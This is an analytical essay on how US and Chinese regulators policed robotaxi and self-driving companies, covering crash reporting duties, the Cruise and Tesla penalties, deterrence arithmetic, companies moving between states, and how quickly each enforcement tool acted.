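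Waymo's next return to the freeways will show what a regulator's approval adds. In California, the company has to satisfy the DMV that its cars can handle construction zones. Where it paused freeway trips voluntarily, it can resume them once its own safety committees are satisfied, as it did in June.

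## Reporting duties, false statements and fines

A regulator can question a recall or restrict a permit only if it knows what the cars have been doing, and the company usually knows first. Since 2021 NHTSA has therefore required companies to report crashes involving their driving software. Cruise paid three authorities a little over $2.1 million in total for filing incomplete reports after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Tesla paid no fine in California for misleading advertising, but it changed its wording when the state threatened its licence to sell cars.

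### What companies must report, and how fast

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order under the same legal power as the special order it sent Tesla about the Cybercab, but the general order binds many companies and covers future crashes. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to the companies that NHTSA names and serves with it. They include carmakers, robotaxi operators and software suppliers, some of them very small, such as comma.ai and EasyMile.

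A company must report a crash if its software was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of it. Without those 30 seconds, software that handed control back to the driver just before an impact would leave nothing to report. The deadlines depend on the harm and on whether the car was driving itself or only assisting a driver:

| What happened | Automated driving | Level 2 driver assistance |
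|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Five days | No report for this alone |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the company's car hit something or crashed alone | 15th of the next month | No report |

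The reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint, even if it has not checked the facts. So a company cannot delay its report by continuing to investigate.

The amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 relaxed these duties. Companies previously had one day to report a serious crash and had to send an update on the tenth day. They now have five days, and must send an update only if they learn something materially new about certain items. NHTSA also introduced the $1,000 threshold and stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes in which a tow was the only consequence. Some people had expected the Trump administration to repeal the order, but the law firm Sidley concluded in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the order's basic structure had survived.

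Five days is a reasonable time to write an accurate report, but a whole fleet may keep running the same faulty software for four more days before NHTSA hears about it. The old one-day deadline doesn't explain why Cruise left the dragging out of its first report, because the company also left it out of its ten-day report.

A bigger weakness is that the order covers only crashes, which it defines as physical impacts. It doesn't require Waymo to report a car that drives past a stopped school bus or into a closed freeway lane without hitting anything. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation because of a media report. The order also doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drove, so the reports alone can't show whether one company's cars crash more often than another's. NHTSA cautions that its charts can count a crash more than once, partly because several companies may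 report it.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. Cruise's omission was in the narrative. If a company keeps the narrative confidential, someone who saw the crash cannot notice that something is missing from it.

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil suit and a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. Even at the full daily fine, a single violation would have to continue for about 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, to reach the cap.

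### What Cruise paid for leaving out the dragging

On 3 October 2023, the day after the crash, a Cruise employee called an analyst at the CPUC. He said that the car had stopped on impact and contacted Cruise's remote staff, but did not mention that it had then moved again with the pedestrian underneath. The commission asked for video two days later. Its staff learned from the DMV on 11 October that a longer recording existed, and Cruise supplied it on 19 October, according to CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023). Cruise wrote on its blog on 24 October that it had "proactively shared information" with its regulators, and the commission treated that statement as a possible second offence.

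The commission's rules prohibit misleading its staff, and leaving out an essential fact can be enough to break them. The commission did not need to prove that Cruise meant to mislead anyone.

In January 2024 Cruise offered to settle by paying $75,000 and providing better data on collisions and stranded cars, and it asked for mediation. The judge refused mediation because Cruise was the only party and would be "negotiating against and with itself". In CPUC's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC* (2024), he asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full story. Cruise raised its offer to that amount, and the commission accepted it in June.

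This penalty was the maximum under the provision that lets the commission fine a passenger carrier instead of suspending or cancelling its permit. Claims Journal (2024) reported it as the maximum the commission could impose. But the commission's December ruling had also cited a general power to fine utilities up to $100,000 per offence, with each day counting separately, which would have allowed a fine of $1.5 million over 15 days. Cruise could have argued that this power did not apply, because the law reserves it for cases where no other penalty exists.

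The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, and SFist (2024) considered the outcome lenient. But NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties* reported that Cruise's permit for passenger service stayed suspended despite the penalty, with no date for its return.

On 26 September 2024 Cruise agreed to an NHTSA consent order, a settlement in which a company accepts a penalty and continuing duties. The *Consent Order* required Cruise to pay $1.5 million for the two incomplete reports. Cruise first described the dragging in a written report to the agency on 3 November 2023, a month after the crash.

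Cruise had a better defence here than at the CPUC, because it gave NHTSA a complete video on 3 October, before it filed the first report, and it is odd to accuse a company of hiding something it has handed over. Still, NHTSA specifically asked for "post-crash details" on the report form, and Cruise had eight more days to add them before its second report. The reporting system would also be very hard for NHTSA to use if it had to watch every video to see what the company had left out of the text.

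The order does not explain the size of the fine, but a rough calculation gives a similar figure. The first report stayed uncorrected for 31 days and the second for 23. If each day counts as a violation, 54 days at the current maximum rate come to $1,505,196. So NHTSA may have collected nearly the most the law allowed for those two reports, which would explain why the fine was small.

The continuing duties were more demanding than the payment. For two years, which NHTSA could extend to three, Cruise had to report every 90 days on:

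- how many cars it ran and how far they drove in each postal district;
- material changes to its driving software;
- known traffic violations, including those for which police had issued no citation;
- the safety measures it used to decide whether to expand or cut back.

Cruise also had to submit a plan for improving its crash reports and meet NHTSA every quarter, with General Motors attending. If Cruise broke the agreement, NHTSA could go straight to a federal court, and Cruise had already given up most of its defences.

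The last sanction was criminal. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. They resolved the charge through a deferred prosecution agreement, which put the case on hold. Cruise admitted the charge, paid $500,000, and had to set up a safety compliance programme and report on it annually for three years, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors will drop the charge if Cruise complies and can revive it if it doesn't.

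This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's report, which did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. The two may be compatible, since someone can leave out a damaging fact to influence an investigation without planning an elaborate deception. But the internet trouble during the meetings can't explain the omissions from two written reports.

### Tesla changes its wording to keep its licence

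California's DMV licenses companies to make and sell cars, and it can suspend those licences for misleading advertising. In May 2021 Tesla was advertising "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", saying the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not do this, and a driver had to supervise them at all times.

The California DMV first accused Tesla in 2022, though its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) dates the accusations to November 2023. Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* gives the formal title of the case, which refers to an amended accusation. The amendment probably explains the two dates.

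Tesla replied that it had relied on the DMV's "implicit approval", because the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had done nothing. It also argued that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). The first argument is somewhat persuasive as a complaint about fairness, because a company that hears no objection for years may reasonably build a brand around a name. It is much weaker as a defence, because the buyers who misunderstood the name had not approved it.

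An administrative judge held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and sided with the DMV. Electrek (2026) reported that the judge placed the name Autopilot in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently shelved the manufacturing licence suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days.

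On 17 February 2026, 63 days after the decision, the California DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the 2023 accusations. That same February, Tesla sued to overturn the ruling, complaining that it unfairly portrayed the company as a fraud, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. Unlike Uber in San Francisco, Tesla complied before contesting the decision.

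A month without a dealer licence costs a company roughly what it would have earned from sales in the state that month, less whatever it recovers from customers who wait. The DMV therefore did not have to work out how large a fine would matter to Tesla. The cost of losing a licence also grows with the business, while a fixed fine becomes easier to pay.

The case is limited evidence of what a licence threat can do. Tesla had to stop using a word, which was a small concession, and it could keep selling the same software to the same people. It might have fought much harder if the DMV had demanded that it switch the software off. The threat also came late. When Tesla complied, it had been using the disputed advertising for more than four and a half years, and 27 months had passed since the accusations of November 2023.

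### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard condition in 1968. Let F be the fine, p the probability that the authorities detect the offence and impose the fine, and G what the offender gains by breaking the rule. A company that cares only about money will obey if

p × F > G

If a company has a one-in-five chance of having to pay a $10 million fine, the fine deters only offences worth less than $2 million. To deter an offence worth G, the fine has to exceed G divided by p, the chance of having to pay, so it must be very large if detection is unlikely.

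Cruise lost $435 million in the third quarter of 2024, when its fleet was out of service, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev (2024). At that rate it would have lost about $1.74 billion in a year, which is a rough guide to its yearly spending, since it had very little income. The fines look like this beside it:

| Fine | Sum | Time in which Cruise lost as much |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC, June 2024 | $112,500 | 34 minutes |
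| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1,500,000 | 7 hours 37 minutes |
| Federal prosecutors, November 2024 | $500,000 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Total | $2,112,500 | 10 hours 43 minutes |

The fines should be compared with what Cruise stood to gain from silence, which nobody has measured. Suppose its managers had believed that keeping quiet gave them a 10% chance of avoiding a one-year suspension, and that a lost year would cost $1.74 billion. Silence would then have had an expected value of $174 million. If they put the probability of a fine at 50%, the fine would have had to exceed $348 million to outweigh that gain, about 165 times what Cruise paid. There is no evidence that anyone at Cruise made this calculation, but the fines would have been too small to change the decision of a manager who did.

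The example also shows a problem with fining companies at a flat daily rate for incomplete reports. NHTSA's maximum daily fine is the same whether the report leaves out a scraped bumper or a person under the car, but a company gains most from hiding the worst crashes, because it could lose a permit over them.

The gap is wider for Tesla, where the maximum fine of $139 million was about 0.01% of the company's $1.4 trillion market value. For a household with $100,000, the same share would be $10.

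The fine needed to deter a company depends on what it would gain by breaking the rule, not on its market value, so a small fine can deter even a very large company if the offence is worth little. But the Cybercab is worth a lot to Tesla. If putting it into service a year early raised the company's value by 1%, Tesla would gain $14 billion. A fine would have to be 100 times the federal maximum to outweigh that, even if Tesla were certain to pay it.

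With a ceiling, the average fine per violation also falls once a company reaches the maximum. If NHTSA could fine Tesla $27,874 for every Cybercab that broke the standards, the 1,000 cars that NHTSA estimated its inquiry covers would cost Tesla about $28 million. The fine would reach the ceiling at 5,000 cars, so at a million cars it would come to $139 each. A company expecting such a penalty would have a reason to build faster. Lawmakers can avoid the problem by setting the maximum as a share of turnover, as the EU's AI Act does.

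Private lawsuits could add to what a company expects to pay. Cruise paid the injured pedestrian $8 million, nearly four times as much as it paid the three authorities. But such lawsuits aren't reliable either. In October 2026 a federal appeals court broke up a class action by Tesla buyers over the company's self-driving claims because the buyers hadn't proved they all saw the same statement, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. Many buyers won't find it worthwhile to sue alone.

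### What comes with a fine

One objection is that this arithmetic leaves out most of the punishment. A company that settles may have to admit what it did, let officials monitor it, and deal with regulators who no longer trust it. Its managers may lose their jobs. These consequences belong in F and could far outweigh the payment.

Monitoring also affects p. If a regulator that used to catch one omission in ten now catches eight in ten, the same fine deters offences worth eight times as much. Cruise's agreement with the prosecutors raised both p and the potential penalty, because Cruise had to report on its own compliance and a serious lapse could revive a criminal charge it had already admitted.

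The consent order itself contains the best evidence that this changed anything. Cruise reviewed all its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all on low-speed crashes without severe injuries. These additions gave NHTSA better information. We cannot tell whether the monitoring would have kept Cruise's reporting honest over several years, because General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024, within about three months of the consent order.

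Cruise also fired nine executives over the crash, according to Lincoln Daily News' *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise*, and the prosecutors gave the company credit for no longer employing the people responsible. Losing a job over a misleading report probably frightens an executive more than a fine that the company pays. But Cruise fired them before any of the three authorities had fined it, and the prosecutors announced a charge only against the company.

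The order of events also suggests that something other than fines made Cruise correct its account. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023, and ten days later Cruise sent NHTSA the first written report that mentioned the dragging. Cruise paid no fine until the following year. The suspension may not have been the only cause, since the dragging was public by then and Cruise had little left to conceal. Investigations that could lead to fines may also have put pressure on the company.

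Other companies probably learned from Cruise that a company can lose its permits for hiding the worst part of a crash. They may well have become more candid as a result, although there is little public evidence either way. If they did, the $2.1 million in fines is unlikely to have been the reason.

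## Moving to another state, and orders that reach beyond one

A regulator can fine a company or threaten its licence only within its own territory, and an American driverless car company has fifty states to choose from. Some people think a strict state achieves little because companies will move to a lenient one. Others think a strict state with a large market changes what companies do everywhere. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this second pattern the "California effect", because California's strict limits on car emissions had spread to the rest of the country.

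The obvious examples are Uber's move to Arizona in 2016 for the first view and Waymo's decision to stop freeway rides nationwide in 2026 for the second.

### Uber takes its cars to Arizona

When California revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 self-driving cars, the company said it was "looking at where we can redeploy these cars", according to DW's *Uber in SF squabble* (2016). Its trials in Pittsburgh continued. The next day, 22 December 2016, trucks took the cars to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads". Arizona required no special permit for testing with a person at the wheel and did not make companies report how often that person had to take over.

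On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's Volvos killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. The safety driver, alone in the car, had been looking at her phone. In San Francisco, Uber had put two employees in each car, but it had since cut the number to one.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside marked crossings. When the software calculated that a collision was imminent, it waited a second before acting, because Uber had added a delay to stop false alarms from causing hard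 braking. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

In November 2019 the board concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks badly and supervising its drivers poorly, and traced both failings to an inadequate safety culture. It listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as another contributing factor. The board recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers, and have experts assess each application before granting a permit.

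Governor Ducey suspended Uber's testing in Arizona on 26 March 2018, eight days after Herzberg's death. Uber had already parked its cars there and everywhere else it tested, so the order took no cars off the road. The episode doesn't show whether he could have enforced the order against a company that kept driving. Uber closed its Arizona operation that May.

Uber escaped California's permit requirement by moving, at least for a while. It is much less clear that staying would have saved Herzberg, because California didn't require a second person in the car either, and Uber had held a California testing permit for a year when the crash happened.

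California would mainly have added information. After the crash, The New York Times reported, based on internal documents, that Uber was struggling in Arizona to reach its target of 13 miles between driver interventions. Waymo was averaging about 5,600 miles in California. These figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap that large would have been hard to miss. California's reports covered only driving in California, so the move kept most of Uber's record out of public view.

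Moving worked for Uber because it was testing its cars. Software can learn to handle junctions about as well in Tempe as in San Francisco, but a company that wants to sell rides to people in San Francisco has to drive there. Uber returned to California with a permit within three months. A company can move its development work much more easily than its market, which will matter for AI developers too.

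### Texas gets a permission it can withdraw

A lenient state can also become stricter after the companies have arrived. From 2017, Texas let driverless cars operate without a state permit as long as they met some basic conditions, such as carrying insurance and being able to obey traffic laws. The same law barred cities from adding their own rules. Police could ticket a company for a traffic violation, but if a fleet kept driving badly, there was no state permit to suspend. That helps explain why Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to keep its cars away at school times.

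Under a law Texas passed in 2025, companies have needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles since the end of May 2026 to run driverless cars commercially. The department can suspend, revoke or restrict that authorisation if the cars endanger the public. Companies must also have plans for dealing with emergency crews. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the rules to cases of robotaxis blocking first responders. More incidents followed before the requirement took effect, including one in March 2026 in which a Waymo car in Houston tried to go the wrong way on a carpool lane, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

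Texas still requires far less than California. The applicant mostly declares that its cars meet the requirements, including compliance with federal safety standards, and it does not have to log a set number of test miles first. So the Cybercab's legal position in Texas also depends partly on Tesla's own certification. If NHTSA eventually rejected that certification, Texas would probably have grounds to act much faster than NHTSA could.

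The department does not appear to have used its new power against any company as of early December 2026. Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides in Austin in November, but that was its own decision. Six months is too short to conclude that Texas is unwilling to act. The companies that went there when it required no permit now have permits they could lose, so the state is already a less reliable refuge.

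### Two companies with drivers in New York

A company can sometimes avoid needing a permit without moving to another state, if the law puts its cars in a different category. New York City's transportation department treated Waymo and Tesla very differently, although both companies' cars had a person in the driver's seat.

Waymo needed permits from both the city and the state to test in New York City. *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that the company drove thousands of miles with its software, submitted 10 reports and met city transportation officials more than 20 times. Waymo still did not get to launch a service, and Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew her support for a bill that would have let it operate in the state outside New York City.

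Tesla began driving Cybercabs around Manhattan and Brooklyn without telling the city, and officials contacted the company after spotting the cars. The New York cars have steering wheels, unlike the ones carrying passengers in Austin. A department spokesperson, Vincent Barone, said Tesla needed no permit because it was testing a Level 2 driver-assistance system. The department classes Waymo's system as Level 4, meaning it can do all the driving itself.

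Tesla is lawfully using a gap here, as it does with its passenger service in the San Francisco Bay Area. The city can defend the distinction, because a driver who knows that the software needs constant supervision may pay more attention than one who expects it to work without help. But the car that killed Herzberg had a safety driver who was supposed to be watching the road. If the worry is that test drivers stop paying attention, it applies at least as much to supervised software. The city also learns less about the company whose software is less capable.

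The permit also gave Waymo little advantage over a competitor without one. Other companies could reasonably conclude that they should describe their software as driver assistance for as long as possible. Bruce Schaller, a transportation analyst who studied Uber's rise in New York, told Khalifeh that Tesla might be trying to build a constituency that could "overwhelm the regulators", though he called this speculation. But Tesla was not yet offering rides to the public in New York, so it had no customers there to mobilise. It would also still need permission from the city and the state to test without supervision.

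### Waymo stops in three states that had not ordered it to

California's restriction of 11 November 2026 applied to Waymo only on freeways in that state. The same day, Waymo stopped offering driverless freeway rides in all five areas where the public could take them, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Two of these areas, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, are in California. The other three, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, are in states that had issued no such order.

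Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that Waymo said it had restricted freeway rides outside California while it reviewed how its cars performed in those markets. That is a reason to look for a problem outside California, but it doesn't explain why Waymo restricted the rides before finishing the review.

The pause probably reached as far as it did because the cars share their software. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA covers every car capable of driverless freeway operation, wherever it drives, and treats the spring's incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area as one defect. Waymo had no good reason to think that a fault found near San Francisco would not also endanger road workers in Arizona.

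Shared software doesn't explain the timing nearly as well. Waymo's cars had been entering closed freeway lanes again since 1 October, and the company kept offering freeway rides until the day of California's order. It may have needed time to investigate, but in May it had stopped them within a day of the Bay Area incidents. The recall report attributes that earlier stop to Waymo's own safety committee. The DMV has since referred to "a prior restriction", but hasn't made clear whether it ordered one itself.

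Fear of liability could explain why the order mattered. Suppose Waymo had continued in Phoenix and one of its cars had hit a road worker on 12 November. The worker's lawyers could have told a jury that a regulator had declared the company's freeway driving an imminent hazard the day before, and that Waymo had stopped only where it was forced to. Federal scrutiny would have given Waymo another reason to stop. NHTSA had opened its query into Waymo's school-bus recall on 6 November, and Waymo would soon have to report the closed-lane defect as well. Waymo would have found it awkward to argue that its cars were safe enough for Florida's freeways while accepting that they were too dangerous for California's.

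Reputation probably mattered less in Waymo's decision to pause than it might seem. The company had a reason to look responsible, because a video of one of its cars trying to get around the Highway Patrol had spread widely. But the public learned of the pause only on 17 November, six days after it began, and a company trying mainly to reassure people would have announced it. Waymo might still have paused partly to avoid a second video.

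So the shared fault probably determined how far the pause extended, and California's order probably determined when it began. The order had no legal force in other states, but it gave the company more reason to stop driving there.

Other cases suggest that this works only when the order concerns a danger that travels with the product:

| Event | What it revealed | What the company did elsewhere |
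|---|---|---|
| California revokes Uber's registrations, 2016 | A missing permit | Kept testing in Pittsburgh and sent the cars to Arizona |
| An Uber car kills a pedestrian in Arizona, 2018 | Dangerous software and poor supervision | Stopped testing everywhere |
| California suspends Cruise, 2023 | Dangerous software, and missing information about a crash | Paused driverless cars in other states within days |
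| California restricts Waymo, 2026 | Cars that enter closed freeway lanes | Paused driverless freeway rides in other states the same day |

Uber could treat the revocation of its registrations as a dispute with one state, because California had told it that the service would have been lawful with a permit. Cruise and Waymo could not plausibly say that their problems were limited to one state. But the second row is a reason not to give regulators too much credit. Uber stopped everywhere before any governor told it to, since a serious enough crash can have the same effect as an order.

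Waymo also gave up fairly little by pausing. The company allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It still carried passengers on more than half a million trips a week on city streets. If one state had ordered it to close its whole service, Waymo might have been much less willing to do the same in other states. Cruise did so, but it was in deeper trouble, and few regulators still trusted it.

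California's order gave Arizona, Florida and Texas no power over Waymo. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that after the May incidents, Waymo gradually brought passengers back to freeways from late July. If Waymo returns to freeways in Phoenix this time while California still keeps it off them, and can't show that the fault is fixed, that will suggest that the risk of defying California's judgement mattered more than the software.

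### China freezes permits for a whole industry

China's central government can act on every city at once, so a company cannot escape its orders by moving from Wuhan to Shenzhen. On 31 March 2026 more than 100 robotaxis run by Baidu, the Chinese internet company, stopped on the streets of Wuhan and stranded their passengers. Local police thought a system fault was the likely cause. In April three national agencies met officials from the cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their safety monitoring. China then stopped issuing new permits for cars that drive without human intervention, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026).

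Under the freeze, companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or enter new cities, but those not involved in the outage could keep running their existing cars. Baidu also had to suspend its service in Wuhan while local authorities investigated.

Pony.ai, which had twice lost permission to test in California, said its services in four Chinese cities were running normally. But the freeze, prompted by another company's failure, could stop it from expanding. Such a freeze is harsh on a careful company, though it gives every company a reason to care whether its rivals' cars are safe. It can also be sensible if regulators don't yet know what caused the failure, because other fleets may have the same weakness.

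Regulators had used a freeze before, for a different purpose. In late 2024 they stopped approving robotaxis for several months to calm public anger in Wuhan, where people feared that Baidu's cars would put taxi drivers out of work. When officials don't have to prove a fault before acting, they can also act when there is none.

The 2026 freeze ended less than three months after Bloomberg reported it. The industry-wide review finished in late June, and by 24 July some cities were issuing permits again, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first permits went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. Since early July, Wuhan residents had been posting videos of Baidu's cars back on the streets, some with safety drivers.

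It is unclear how soon after the outage Baidu's service stopped. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese column, dates the suspension to 1 April, the day after the outage. But 王's newspaper article of 26 June, *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (2026), reports that people in Wuhan had not seen the cars for almost two months, which suggests the service stopped in late April, about four weeks after the outage.

The uncertainty comes partly from how little the authorities disclosed. The ministries did not answer reporters' questions about the freeze, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. By late July, neither the government nor Baidu had published details of what made the cars stop. Baidu may have convinced the regulators that it had fixed the fault, but passengers using its cars again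 in Wuhan had no way to check.

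## Which tools worked, and how long they took

Outsiders can't tell exactly when Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan, but most of the American cases have firm dates. California's orders against permits and registrations came 6 to 22 days after the event that prompted them, and the driving they covered stopped almost at once. NHTSA's two disputes over self-certification lasted much longer, and neither took a car off the road.

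### The timetable

Both counts of days in this table start from the triggering event, so if they are equal, the company stopped on the day of the order. The last four columns give the results of the stop, cure, compliance and deterrence tests.

| Case and tool | Triggering event | Days to order | Days to halt | Time to return | Stop | Cure | Compliance | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
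| Uber: registrations revoked | Launch without a permit, 14 December 2016 | 7 | 7 | 77 days | Yes | Yes, it got a permit | No known breach in California | Unclear |
| Pony.ai: driverless testing permit suspended | Crash, 28 October 2021 | 22 | 22 | Apparently never | Yes | Yes | No, it lost a second permit | Unclear |
| Cruise: driverless permits suspended | Crash, 2 October 2023 | 22 | 22 | Never | Yes | Not shown | Unclear, the business closed | Perhaps |
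| Waymo: freeway driving restricted | Incidents from 5 November 2026 | 6 (177 from 18 May) | 6 | Not by 30 November | Yes | Not yet | Too early | Unclear |
| Zoox: federal investigation | Self-certification, 2022 | No order | No paid rides to halt | Paid rides allowed in July 2026 | Claim withdrawn after about three years | Yes, by exemption | No known breach | No, Tesla certified the Cybercab |
| Cybercab: audit and special order | Launch, 3 September 2026 | 7, for answers only | Not halted | Does not apply | No | Open | Open | Open |
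| Tesla advertising: threat to dealer licence | Advertisements of May 2021 | About 55 months | About 57 months | Licence never lost | Yes | Yes | No known breach | Unclear |
| Waymo: June freeway recall | Incidents of 18 May 2026 | No order; report on day 25 | 1 | 37 days | Yes, before the recall | No | Yes, filed on time | Unclear |

Only the Zoox case gives a fairly clear result on deterrence. Zoox's three-year argument with NHTSA did not deter Tesla from certifying its own vehicle.

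How long the DMV took to restrict Waymo depends on where the count starts. The fairest start is probably 1 October, when Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again, because it measures how long the public was exposed to a repair that had failed. The order came 41 days later, on 11 November, though the DMV may not have known about the October incidents at the time. Counting from 18 May gives 177 days, which makes the DMV look slow, but Waymo kept its driverless cars off freeways for 37 of those days, and the DMV had reason to see whether the June software worked. Counting from 5 November gives six days, which is too generous to the DMV because this was the second failure.

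In the permit cases, almost all of the delay came before the order. The DMV received the full video 11 days after the Cruise crash and suspended the company's permits 11 days later, on day 22. Bigger penalties would not have shortened either period by much, but faster access to the company's footage might have.

The name of an order is a poor guide to how long it lasts. The California Assembly Transportation Committee calls the first action against Pony.ai a revocation and the second a suspension, but reports from the time reverse those labels. Insurance Journal's *California Halts Pony.Ai's Driverless Testing Permit After Accident* (2021) describes the first as a suspension of the company's driverless testing permit, the first suspension of its kind. TechNode's *California revokes Pony.ai permit in blow to company's self-driving aspirations* (2022) reports that on 24 May 2022 the DMV revoked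 the company's permit to test with drivers. According to The Robot Report, the department was worried about the driving records of three of Pony.ai's 71 safety drivers. The DMV returned the revoked permit after about seven months, but Pony.ai seems never to have recovered the suspended one.

### NHTSA and its deadlines

NHTSA opened the Cybercab audit on launch day, acting faster than California did with any of its orders. But Tesla's sworn answers were not due until 30 October, 57 days later.

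That is not slow by NHTSA's standards. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, found that 26 of 27 defect investigations in a sample from 2018 and 2019 missed their timeliness targets, as did seven of eight in a sample from 2021.

| Type of investigation | Target in days | Average days open, 2018–2019 sample | Average days open, 2021 sample |
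|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 | 617 | 296 |
| Engineering analysis | 365 | 1,001 | 307 |
| Petition from the public | 120 | 339 | 175 |
| Recall query | 120 | 488 | None reported |
| Audit query | 120, set by the auditors | 1,053 | None reported |

Part of NHTSA's apparent speedup may be due to when the auditors counted. Half of the 2021 investigations were still open, and cases opened that year had had less time to run than those from 2018. Eleven of the 27 older cases were also unfinished, so their final averages must be higher than the table shows.

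The Cybercab inquiry is an audit query. It will finish on 1 January 2027 if it meets the auditors' 120-day benchmark, or in July 2029 if it takes as long as the 2018–2019 average. Tesla could have built many more cars by the later date. That date is only a rough estimate, because the sample contained few audit queries and NHTSA may well give such a prominent case priority.

NHTSA's staff gave the auditors several reasons for the delays. They had too much correspondence, manufacturers asked for extensions, and managers needed time to word their refusals of petitions tactfully. They also put cooperative relations with manufacturers first. In April 2021, one manufacturer asked for more time to answer questions. NHTSA agreed that month but finished the memorandum recording the extension four months after the manufacturer's documents were due.

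More staff did not obviously lead to more investigations. NHTSA's defects office grew 63%, from 54 full-time employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021. It opened an average of 17 preliminary evaluations and four engineering analyses a year from 2018 to 2021, compared with 18 and five a year from 2015 to 2017. NHTSA asked for 26 more positions in its 2023 budget. In early 2025, the Trump administration dismissed some of the agency's staff, including people who worked on automated vehicles.

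The problem also predates driverless taxis. Automotive Fleet's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015) describes an earlier audit, ordered after General Motors' ignition switch recalls, that criticised the same office for its data analysis, staffing, training and use of its powers. The problem has lasted through several administrations, so no single administration's politics can be the main cause.

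### Why some orders came quickly

The difference in speed has three obvious explanations. It may depend on whether the law requires the company to prove that it is safe or the regulator to prove that it isn't. An injury or an alarming video may force officials to hurry. Or regulators may move fastest against a company that has hidden something from them.

Concealment explains the least about how quickly the DMV acted. The DMV accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information and took 22 days to suspend it. It also took 22 days to act against Pony.ai, and six to act against Waymo, though no accusation of that kind was reported against either. If anything, the missing footage delayed the Cruise order. Pony.ai is an imperfect comparison because federal officials later audited whether its crash reports were timely and accurate. Its first report to them came 15 days after the crash, according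 to NHTSA (2022). But there is no sign that the DMV acted because of Pony.ai's reporting.

The Pony.ai case is also the best evidence that regulators can act without an injury. The crash hurt nobody and involved no other vehicle, yet the DMV acted exactly as fast as it did against Cruise. In Austin, however, no regulator stopped Waymo's cars, even though the school-bus incidents there were about as alarming as incidents without injuries can be.

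Video may have mattered more with Waymo. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that footage of the car trying to pass the Highway Patrol spread widely in the same week as the order. The May incidents had led to no publicly known order. But by November Waymo's cars had also repeated the fault after a recall, which alone would have been a good reason to act, so we can't tell from this case how much the video mattered.

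The burden of proof best explains which tools worked and how long they took. California could stop Pony.ai, Cruise and Waymo before hearing their objections, while NHTSA has to prove its case against the Cybercab before it can stop it.

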